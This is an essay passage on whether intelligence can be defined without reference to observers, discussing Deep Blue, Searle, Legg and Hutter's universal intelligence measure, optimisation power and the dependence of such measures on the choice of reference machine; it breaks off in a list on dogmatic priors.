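# Can intelligence be defined without reference to observers?

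## What would it mean for intelligence to depend on an observer?

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have not agreed on a single definition of intelligence, partly because they disagree about what sort of property it is. Some researchers define it as the ability to achieve goals and hold that, like weight, it is a fact about a system regardless of what anyone thinks. Others compare it to beauty and hold that a person, an animal or a program is intelligent only in the judgement of observers. An entire population could be wrong about how intelligent something is on the first view, but it is hard to say what they would be wrong about on the second.

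Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s, drew judgements of both sorts. On 10 February 1996, in the first game of a match against the world champion Garry Kasparov, it moved a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. Human players make such sacrifices by intuition, because the benefit usually lies too far ahead to calculate, and Kasparov did not think a computer would ever make one. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he recalled that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He lost the game. He later learned that the machine, which could examine more than 100 million positions a second, had calculated the possible lines to the point, six moves on, where it won the pawn back. Kasparov wondered whether a move that he would have made for completely different reasons still counted as intelligent, and he left the question open.

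Others had firmer opinions. During the rematch of May 1997, which an improved Deep Blue won, the computer scientist David Gelernter denied in *How Hard Is Chess* that the machine could think. He gave it no more of a mind than a flowerpot, because it wanted nothing and cared about nothing. Murray Campbell, one of the IBM scientists behind the machine, said that there was "no psychology at work" in it, according to a text that circulated in Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a thread on an academic mailing list. Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, thought the machine "a little bit" intelligent. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he argued that it was too narrow to be more than that, since it could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. None of them disputed that the machine worked by searching through enormous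 numbers of positions, or that it played superb chess.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who hears of this quarrel may conclude that intelligence "depends on the observer". That phrase can express any of three claims:

- People choose what the word "intelligence" means.
- People find out who or what is intelligent by observing.
- Being intelligent consists in being judged intelligent.

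Only the last of these makes intelligence observer-dependent. A property is observer-dependent when it consists, at least partly, in how some observer responds to the thing that has it.

The claim about words is true of every word. Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, notes that boats swim in Russian but not in English. Speakers of the two languages use the verb differently, but this doesn't change how any boat moves through the water. Similarly, people might have used another word for pumping, but Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, insists that hearts pumping blood is an actual fact, not a decision about labels. Some of the quarrel over Deep Blue may be verbal too. McDermott takes the essence of intelligence to be breadth, while Gelernter asks for wants and feelings, and a machine could have a little of what McDermott means and none of what Gelernter means. Once they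 explain their usage, they may have nothing left to argue about. Their different uses of the word don't make anyone's reaction to the machine part of the property itself.

People learn about intelligence by watching and listening, but that does not make intelligence depend on an observer. A doctor learns about a fever from a thermometer, but the fever is not the reading. Kasparov likewise treated his impression at the board as evidence that he could later correct, and he introduced the correction with the words "Later I discovered the truth." Searle's Chinese room thought experiment relies on the possibility of a similar mistake. In the version that New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) retells, a man who knows no Mandarin sits in a room and follows written instructions to turn the Mandarin notes that come through a slot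 into convincing Mandarin replies. To people outside, he seems to know the language, but Searle concludes that there is no understanding of Mandarin in the room. Many people reject that conclusion, but whether or not it is right, it makes sense only if understanding a language is different from giving outsiders the impression of understanding it.

The same goes for the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes it as the rule that people should grant that a computer is intelligent if it can pass for human in online chat. Someone can accept that rule only as a way of finding out whether a computer is intelligent, and believe that the judges will sometimes be wrong.

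The claim that being intelligent consists in being judged so is much stronger. In its crudest version, Kasparov made no mistake at the board. Deep Blue was intelligent for him that afternoon and became less so when he heard the explanation, though the machine had not changed. A more careful defender would appeal to how suitable observers would respond, perhaps well-informed ones with time to reflect. She can then admit that a hasty judge can go wrong and that a creature nobody has met may be intelligent. But she still makes the responses part of what intelligence is. If the suitable observers' responses changed while the machine, its tasks and its results stayed the same, her account implies that the machine's intelligence would change too, unless she permanently fixes the word's meaning by the responses such observers have today.

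Kasparov himself asked yet another question, whether the intelligence of an action depends on who or what takes it. A year later, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he described the issue as whether artificial intelligence must copy human thinking or whether people should judge it by the end result. Both questions concern what goes on inside the player and whether that matters. Someone could answer that it matters a great deal without referring to an observer.

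### One-place and two-place properties

Logicians call a property one-place if a thing has it by itself, as a number is prime, and two-place if it holds between the thing and something else, as one person is taller than another. Confusion sets in when a word looks one-place and is not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, takes his example from old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. In his essay, Read the Sequences' *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, an artist called Fred sees nothing odd in this. The monster may be an alien, Fred reasons, but it is not stupid, so it can surely see that women are sexier than its own slimy kind. Fred's mistake is to treat a function of two arguments,

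Sexiness: Admirer, Entity → [0, ∞),

as though it were a function of one,

Sexiness: Entity → [0, ∞).

The expression on the right means only that the result is a non-negative number. Fred has left out the admirer because he is always the admirer.

Yudkowsky then shows how to make Fred's way of talking correct. Programmers can give a function one of its arguments in advance, a technique called "currying" after the mathematician Haskell Curry. Giving 2 to the function *plus* produces a new function that adds 2 to its input. In the same way, giving Fred to *Sexiness* produces a function of the entity alone, which Yudkowsky labels Sexiness_20934. Its definition refers to features such as curves, skin texture and clothing, but not to Fred. The woman on the cover scores 5 on it. The monster chooses by a different function, Sexiness_72546, on which the same woman scores 0.01 and a slime mould scores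 3. These scores don't contradict each other, and Fred and the monster can agree on all of them.

This result supports both sides of the question about intelligence. It shows how people with opposite tastes can agree on a measurement. But suppose Fred's taste changes next year. The value of Sexiness(Fred, woman) will change with it, while Sexiness_20934(woman) will still be 5. The formula no longer depends on Fred, but the only reason to call it "sexiness", rather than any of millions of other formulas, was that Fred used it. Somebody could likewise write down the criteria a panel of judges uses to pick out clever people, delete the judges' names and present the result as a measure of the person alone. We can therefore conclude little from the absence of an observer in a formula until we know why its author chose it.

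Having a second argument also doesn't make a property depend on an observer. Speed, for example, is relative to a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Physicists sometimes call the frame an "observer", which is misleading because an empty carriage can serve as the frame. In a similar example from Yudkowsky's essay, a building is on the left or the right of the road depending on the direction of travel. Properties like these are relative to a standard. They have a value only once something else is fixed, but they don't require anyone's response.

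Money does depend on people's responses. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note functions as money only because people collectively accept it as money, as Searle explains in *Human Social Reality and Language*. In *Searle and Menger on Money*, the philosopher Emma Tieffenbach (2010) disputes that this acceptance must be collective, and looks for a counter-example in the economist Carl Menger's account of money. Even if traders acting separately can do what Searle assigns to the group, the note still depends on somebody's willingness to take it. Money is not a matter of personal taste, however, because a man who declares that euros are worthless paper is wrong, and any shopkeeper can show him so. By contrast, nothing beyond Fred's own response could show him that he is wrong about whom he finds attractive, though how far admirers agree is a matter for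 research.

### Searle's distinction

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) divides the features of the world into intrinsic, or observer-independent, features and observer-relative ones. An object on his desk has a certain mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks about it, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. Similarly, it is an intrinsic fact that the moon causes the tides and an observer-relative fact that the moon is beautiful tonight. His rough test is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings.

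Searle keeps this distinction separate from the everyday one between fact and opinion. That an object is a screwdriver is observer-relative, but it is also a fact that anyone can check, while the beauty of the moon is both observer-relative and a matter of opinion. So even if intelligence depended on an observer, some judgements about it could be better than others, and whether something is intelligent might be a matter of fact, as whether something is money is. But Searle concludes that a thing can have an observer-relative feature only if it seems to have it. If intelligence were such a feature, nothing could be intelligent without seeming so to someone, in some suitable sense.

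The rough test needs care with intelligence, because a world without sentient beings would contain neither clever people nor anyone to observe them. Searle allows for this by counting mental states as intrinsic features of whoever has them. A fairer question is whether an animal could be intelligent if no other creature ever met it or formed a view of it.

Searle's own answer differs for people and machines. In a 2014 essay quoted by New Savanna, he writes that when he adds 2 and 2 the computation is observer-independent, but that when his pocket calculator does the same sum the computation is observer-relative. The calculator goes through a series of electrical states, which amount to addition only for someone who can interpret them. He makes the argument for this in the 1990 address. On the standard definition, he says, a computer is anything whose states can be assigned 0s and 1s, so the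 wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it matches the program's structure. He concedes that a tighter definition, requiring the right causal relations among the states, would probably exclude the wall. He does not think it would help, because someone outside the system would still have to assign the symbols.

Searle is even blunter about machine intelligence. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence". Hibbard objects that the danger from such machines lies in their behaviour, whether or not they are conscious. The New Savanna post makes a similar objection: if a machine were one day arguing with its makers, it would hardly matter what they called the processes inside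 it. Neither reply weakens Searle's thesis about computation, but they do show that whether a machine computes is a separate question from what it can do. Searle also thinks that people really have intelligence, so he does not hold that intelligence in general depends on an observer.

### Three candidate forms

An *agent* is a system that acts. Its *environment* is everything that it acts on and receives signals from. A *goal* is any standard that ranks possible outcomes as better or worse for the purpose at hand, whether or not the agent wants anything. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, the agent was the machine, the environment was the board, the opponent and the clock, and the goal was to win.

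Let *I* stand for intelligence, and let whatever comes after a semicolon be something that one must fix before *I* has a value. There are then three forms that a definition could take:

- *I*(system)
- *I*(system; goals and environments)
- *I*(system; observer)

Everyday speech suggests *I*(system), as when someone calls a child bright without mentioning an observer. Gelernter's remarks also have this form, since he looks for wants and feelings inside the machine and finds none.

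The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so their view has the form *I*(system; goals and environments). McDermott's verdict on Deep Blue fits the same form. Deep Blue does superbly if the goal is to win at chess and fails completely if the goal is to pick up a pawn, and he rates it lower because of the many things it cannot do. Chess players use a narrow measure of this kind, the Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's results against rated opponents. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts today's programs at about 3600 on that scale. The rating is meaningful only relative to chess and the pool of opponents, but it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the programs.

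The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing's concept of intelligence as response-dependent, meaning that it applies to a thing because of the responses the thing produces in suitable observers. On this reading, intelligence has the form *I*(system; observer). With Kasparov as the observer, Deep Blue's value was high during the first game and lower once he knew about the calculation, although he still granted the machine an inflexible, "weird kind" of intelligence. With Gelernter as the observer, the value was zero throughout.

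Defining intelligence by goals and environments seems to make it independent of observers, like speed, and defining it by reference to an observer seems to make it more like sexiness, but this distinction may fail because someone has to say which goals count and which environments matter most. Searle's view adds a further difficulty. He holds that nature, apart from its conscious parts, contains no purposes, and that an unconscious thing has a function only because conscious observers or users assign it one. For him, it is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, but saying that its function is to pump blood presupposes that someone values survival. If a machine's goals are like the heart's function, then a definition that mentions only goals and environments may still depend on an observer.

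## Can intelligence be defined as the ability to achieve goals?

### Intelligence as selection

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) asked whether people could build a machine that solves problems too hard for its builders. He put aside the "real" nature of intelligence and started from the fact that people have problems and want answers. Answers, he pointed out, are easy to produce. A child who doodles mathematical symbols at random may eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which is true. The equation's 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 possible signs, can be encoded in 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules are read as binary digits, a cubic centimetre of air produces that code more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the air produces false equations just as often, and the child is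 equally ready to write cos²x + sin²x = 2. Once the child has learned some mathematics, he stops writing the false versions and so becomes, as Ashby put it, "not more but less productive".

Ashby concluded that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. In one test for children, an examiner shows a child a model car, a dog and a shoe, hides them, covers the dog and asks what is under the cover. The child has to select one word from all those she could say. Similarly, an animal survives by selecting actions that keep its food and water within the limits its body can stand. In *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), Ashby described intelligent processes in both people and computers as the goal-seeking ones, "those that show high power of appropriate selection". He added that neither people nor computers can select better than chance without receiving and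 processing information.

Selection also has a size, which Ashby measured in bits. A choice between two possibilities is one bit, and each doubling of the possibilities adds another. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then picks out Green's number from 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Both select the same plumber, but the secretary's selection is larger because it is made from a larger set.

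Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* contains an exercise on the same point. A penny stamp consists of 15,000 printed dots, each at one of ten intensities, so choosing the intensity of every dot is a selection of about 50,000 bits. The Queen, who picks the stamp from three submitted designs, makes a selection of about 1.6 bits. The amount of selection is therefore relative to a standard, the set of alternatives, but it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the stamp.

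Ashby used the same reasoning to answer people who said that a machine can only select what its designer made it select. A gardener who chooses a sieve makes a small selection, and the sieve makes a much larger one when it separates the stones from the soil. But Ashby's account leaves out the range of things a system can do. A sieve selects appropriately, but nobody would call it intelligent, because it can do only one thing.

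### From seventy definitions to one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. One psychologist defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, another as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter found that many of the definitions describe a property of an individual interacting with an environment. Many also connect intelligence with success at some goal and the ability to adapt to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

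A few of the definitions mention other people. The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to quickly find a solution in what appears "to observers" to be an immense search space. The psychologist Howard Gardner defined an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that are "valued within one or more cultural settings". By Gardner's definition, a person could become less intelligent because her culture stopped valuing what she does. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention other people. But they admit that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, so their claim to objectivity has to rest on the property they picked out, not on their use of the word "intelligence".

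The definition also doesn't mention reasoning, planning or learning, which appear in many other definitions. Legg and Hutter regard these as means to success. An agent that could not plan would do badly in many environments, so a measure of success already reflects the ability to plan. A very different kind of agent might succeed through abilities that humans lack, and these would also count towards its intelligence.

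### Actions, observations and rewards

In order to turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had to decide how an agent learns what its goal is. A tester can explain a task to a person but not to a dog. Dog trainers get round this by giving the dog a treat when it does the right thing, and Legg and Hutter do the same for all agents. In every round the environment sends the agent an observation, such as "cold" or "warm", and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but since an environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else, this one goal can stand in for many. (Whether a goal of this kind really belongs to the agent is a separate question.)

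The rounds produce a history of observations, rewards and actions:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

An agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment, written μ, is a rule that takes the history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. These definitions don't specify what the agent is made of or how it works inside, so a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard can be an agent.

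Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before the coins settle whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins, so the reward is either $1 or nothing. The guess is the action, and the number of heads is the observation. Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which have exactly one head. A player who always guesses 1 therefore wins half the rounds, while one who always guesses 0, or always guesses 2, wins a quarter.

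If the coins are biased, another guess may be better. When each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and exactly one head in 32%. A player who keeps count will eventually notice this and switch to guessing 2, while a player who always guesses 1 will not, although the two may have done equally well with fair coins. This is why the definition refers to a wide range of environments.

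### The value of an agent in an environment

The next step is to give each agent a single score for each environment. The rewards can be added up, but if a game never ends, the total may grow without limit. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the first has about 900 and the second 936. Which is better depends on how much early rewards matter compared with late ones.

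Researchers often deal with this by multiplying a reward by a constant factor for each round of delay. If the factor is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts as only 0.42. But someone has to choose the factor, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence that didn't depend on that choice. They therefore admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Each environment then determines how much an early success is worth.

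The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it could pay out a dollar a round forever. It would satisfy the rule if the prize were half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, because the prizes would then add up to 1. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head expects to win half of each prize, so her value in this environment is 0.5.

### Weighting the environments

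Legg and Hutter count every environment that respects the limit on rewards and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite, so some have to count for more than others.

They give more weight to simple environments for a reason drawn from ordinary intelligence tests. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next number it gives is 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simplest rule that fits. They are applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. If simple environments have more weight, agents that follow this principle will do better on average.

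More intelligent agents will not do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes one by one, asking "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and any alert player soon answers "Yes" every time. Unknown to the players, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and attribute the other player's survival to "dumb luck". Their definition therefore concerns an agent's expected success across many environments, which a single lucky escape does little to change.

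To measure how simple an environment is, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The complexity of an environment, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^−K(μ), so each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

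The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum of its values in all these environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum is easier to follow in a made-up case with only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Agent A does very well in the simplest environment and poorly in the other two, while agent B does the reverse.

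| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | A's value | A's weighted value | B's value | B's weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.875 | | 0.525 | | 0.5 |

Agent A has a slightly higher weighted total, although B does better in two of the three environments and has a much higher simple average (0.67 against 0.43). An observer might well be more impressed by B. Her opinion would not change either total, but she could fairly ask why the first environment should count for more than the other two together.

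### What the formula implies about particular agents

Deep Blue has a very high value in the chess environment. But chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue does badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low, below that of a simple program that keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this program repeats whatever has worked best so far, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can pick up simple regularities in a great many environments. This ranking is close to McDermott's verdict on Deep Blue, except that the formula uses a fixed rule instead of his judgement to decide how much breadth matters.

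AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that might have produced its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence either, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Legg and Hutter compare this to the definition of a random sequence as one without any significant pattern. Mathematicians do not treat randomness as a matter of opinion just because nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

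Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not have much more universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They had no experimental results to settle the matter. Their definition is far from one based on judgement, since it allows that nearly everyone might be wrong about how intelligent human beings are.

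### Why Legg and Hutter call the measure objective

Legg and Hutter call a test objective if it makes no appeal to "subjective assessments such as the opinions of human judges". They rated eleven tests and definitions of machine intelligence on objectivity and eleven other properties. The Turing test and three variants of it failed on objectivity, while their own measure, universal intelligence, passed on everything except practicality. Legg and Hutter did the rating themselves and admit that some of the scores are debatable, so the ratings are better evidence of what they mean by "objective" than of how good their measure is.

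They object to human judges because the result of the Turing test changes with the judges. In one contest the judges took a person for a machine, and one of them explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which is related to universal intelligence but which people can take, avoids this problem. Candidates find the missing letter in series such as a, d, g, j, _ (the answer is m), and the test grades the difficulty of each series by a version of complexity that a computer can calculate. Each series has one continuation that is clearly simpler than the rest, so the examiner's opinion of the candidate doesn't affect the mark.

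Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of reference machine can affect which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

Another objection is that a machine might score well without any real intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how an agent gets its results, so they would call a machine intelligent if it could solve a huge range of problems by looking up the answers. They reply to Searle's Chinese room in the same way. Any understanding that helps an agent do better in some environment already raises its score, they argue, and understanding that never affects performance has no practical importance.

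This reply explains what Legg and Hutter want to measure, but it does not show that Block and Searle are wrong about minds. Gelernter could also accept every number in the formula and still deny that a high-scoring machine has a mind. However, these objections are about what happens inside the machine, so they do not support the view that intelligence, like beauty, depends on the observer.

### Optimisation power

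Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from outcomes instead of rewards. His measure requires a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which is a ranking of them from best to worst. To find out how much optimisation power a system has exerted, one counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it brought about, and compares this with the number of all possible outcomes:

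optimisation power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose that there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system brings about the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, which is one in 256, or one in 2⁸, so the system has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. The best outcome would have given 10 bits. A result in the better half of the ranking, which a random choice would achieve half the time, may be worth only 1 bit. This measure is close to Ashby's measure of selection, but here the ranking defines what makes a selection appropriate.

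The figure also depends on what would have happened without the system. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they often are not. If one of the best four outcomes would have occurred half the time anyway, bringing about the fourth best takes only 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, therefore includes a "default distribution", the probabilities of the outcomes if the system does nothing or takes some default action.

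Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from how impressive a solution seems to people. People may give no credit for solving a problem that a chimpanzee could not solve, because the solution is obvious to them. He thinks this partly explains why many people say that AI has made no progress, since they count only solutions that would take them some effort. People also tend to judge all of a program's answers by how hard the program was to write. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the machine has to search for good moves again in every game. Yudkowsky says that a measure of impressiveness would have to include a good deal about how human beings approach problems. That would make it observer-dependent, which is one reason he keeps it separate from optimisation power.

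Readers commenting on the essay objected that Yudkowsky's measure ignores how many attempts a system needs. It also doesn't distinguish an easy search from a hard one. For example, a climber who always walks uphill will reach the top of a landscape with a single hill, but may get stuck on a low hill in a landscape of the same size with many hills. Finding the highest point counts for the same number of bits in both landscapes, although the second search is harder for most climbers. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to measure effort, because what is hard for one kind of search may be easy for another.

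### Should a definition take resources into account?

Another reader pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on the risks of AI, addresses this problem in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but he doubts anyone would say his intelligence had gone up. He therefore proposes dividing an agent's optimisation power by the resources it uses. The result is what Yudkowsky calls "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" refers to breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but humans can learn to build both.

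Legg and Hutter's definition largely avoids the problem of the gift. They define an agent as a rule for choosing actions, and a bank balance is not part of the rule. It belongs to the environment, where it affects what happens when the agent tries to buy something. A fair comparison puts two agents in the same environments, and so gives them the same amount of money. The formula therefore gives the same result as Muehlhauser's verdict without dividing by anything.

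Researchers disagree about whether to count resources inside the agent, such as brain size or computing power. Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence should leave these out. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Efficiency matters a great deal to engineers, but Legg and Hutter treat it as a separate quantity, which is how much intelligence a system gets from a given amount of computation. The rat example does seem to be a reason not to divide performance by all the resources an agent uses. Division would also require a common unit for those resources, since one machine may need less time than another but more energy. The unit would have to be chosen before intelligence could have a value, but this choice would not make the definition depend on an observer's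 response.

Muehlhauser is not much troubled by such cases, because he does not claim to have captured the everyday meaning of "intelligence". He thinks many arguments about intelligence are about words, like the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, and he asks readers to substitute "efficient cross-domain optimization" wherever he writes "intelligence". This avoids disputes over the word, but someone who thinks intelligence depends on the observer can agree with everything he says about optimisation and reply that she was talking about something else.

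In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet also defines intelligence by efficiency, but he means how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from those it has already met. Suppose two people begin with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at a new board game, one after ten practice games and the other after a thousand. On Chollet's definition, the first has shown more intelligence.

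Chollet's reason is that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system perform very well at a particular task even if it could not learn a different one. Deep Blue, for example, got much of its chess knowledge from its programmers. Legg and Hutter's formula gives some credit for fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward. But unlike Chollet's definition, it makes no deduction for what an agent knows at the start.

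### The missing observer

None of these definitions refers to an observer's response. Each does need some input before it yields a value: a set of possibilities for Ashby, environments and their weights for Legg and Hutter, a preference ordering for Yudkowsky, and a range of tasks for Chollet. People have to supply these inputs, so their preferences may still affect the result. But once the inputs are fixed, what anyone thinks of the agent makes no difference. If everyone who had watched agents A and B changed their minds about which was more intelligent, the totals would still be 0.525 and 0.5.

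People's responses can still matter as part of a task. A car dealer succeeds only if customers decide to buy, so their decisions affect her value in that environment, just as how the coins land affects a player's value in the Two Coins Game. But their opinion of her intelligence is not a separate term in the sum. A customer who buys a car adds the same amount to her score whether he thinks she is brilliant or a fool.

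## Does the result depend on who chooses the tasks and their weights?

In the made-up example with three environments, agent A beat agent B by 0.525 to 0.5, because the environment that suits A had the shortest program. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose that another reference machine needs 3 bits for the first environment, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The agents act as they did before and earn the same rewards, but the first and third weights change places:

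| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | A's value | A's weighted value | B's value | B's weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Second | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 0.875 | | 0.2625 | | 0.65 |

B's total is now more than twice A's. A scores higher only if the first environment has more than about 55% of the total weight. Its weight was 57% on the old machine and is 14% on the new one.

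Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of reference machine can change the result, but they also write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". Both statements can be true only if the machine is chosen on some basis other than personal preference.

### When a constant matters

Mathematicians usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant because of the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can imitate any other once it has a suitable translation program. Suppose the shortest program for some object is 5,000 bits long on one machine, and a second machine needs a 300-bit program to imitate the first. The second machine can produce the object from at most 5,300 bits. The extra 300 bits are the same for every object, so Kolmogorov complexity is fixed up to a constant. If the object is a long book whose shortest program takes millions of bits, the constant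 makes almost no difference.

This constant can make an enormous difference in the formula for universal intelligence. An extra 300 bits would divide an environment's weight by a number with 91 digits. Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. A constant of 300 bits is longer than the whole program for any of those few. In the example above, changing program lengths by at most 2 bits was enough to reverse the ranking.

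The most thorough study of the problem, Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), explains why the constant does little harm when a program only has to predict. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, and gives more weight to simple explanations, will make a limited number of extra mistakes if it starts from a different machine, because it sees the right digit after each prediction and can correct itself. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If it initially assumes that opening a certain door is fatal, it will never open the door and never learn that the assumption was wrong.

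### How to build an unfair machine

Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) shows how to make almost any agent rank highly. The method is to choose an environment and design a machine that produces it from the one-bit program "1", which gives that environment a weight of one half. Programs for all other environments must begin with a row of zeros, followed by the ordinary program. With eleven zeros, those environments together weigh less than a thousandth. An agent's universal intelligence is then almost exactly half its value in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking to near the top.

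Leike and Hutter apply a similar idea to AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same machine. AIXI uses the weights of the environments as its prior, which is what it believes before it has any experience. They ask what happens if somebody chooses the prior with bad intentions.

Leike and Hutter start with any rule for acting that a computer could follow, such as "always press the left button". They then describe an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the rule. The first time the agent breaks it, the reward drops to zero forever, which they call "hell". The hostile prior gives this environment a weight of, say, 0.5 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.005. Every environment still has some weight, so the prior meets the formal requirements.

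AIXI therefore starts with a prior that makes hell 100 times as likely as the ordinary mixture. Obeying the rule gives it no evidence against this prior, because the two look identical until it breaks the rule. Breaking the rule would yield nothing in hell and a total reward of at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 1/101, slightly less than 0.01. So AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

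Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for each digit, 0 or 1, that it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior for a rule that gets only every third digit right, AIXI follows the rule and does worse than guessing by coin toss.

The same construction has three consequences for the measure:

- An AIXI that has a dogmatic prior can come as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on the ordinary scale.
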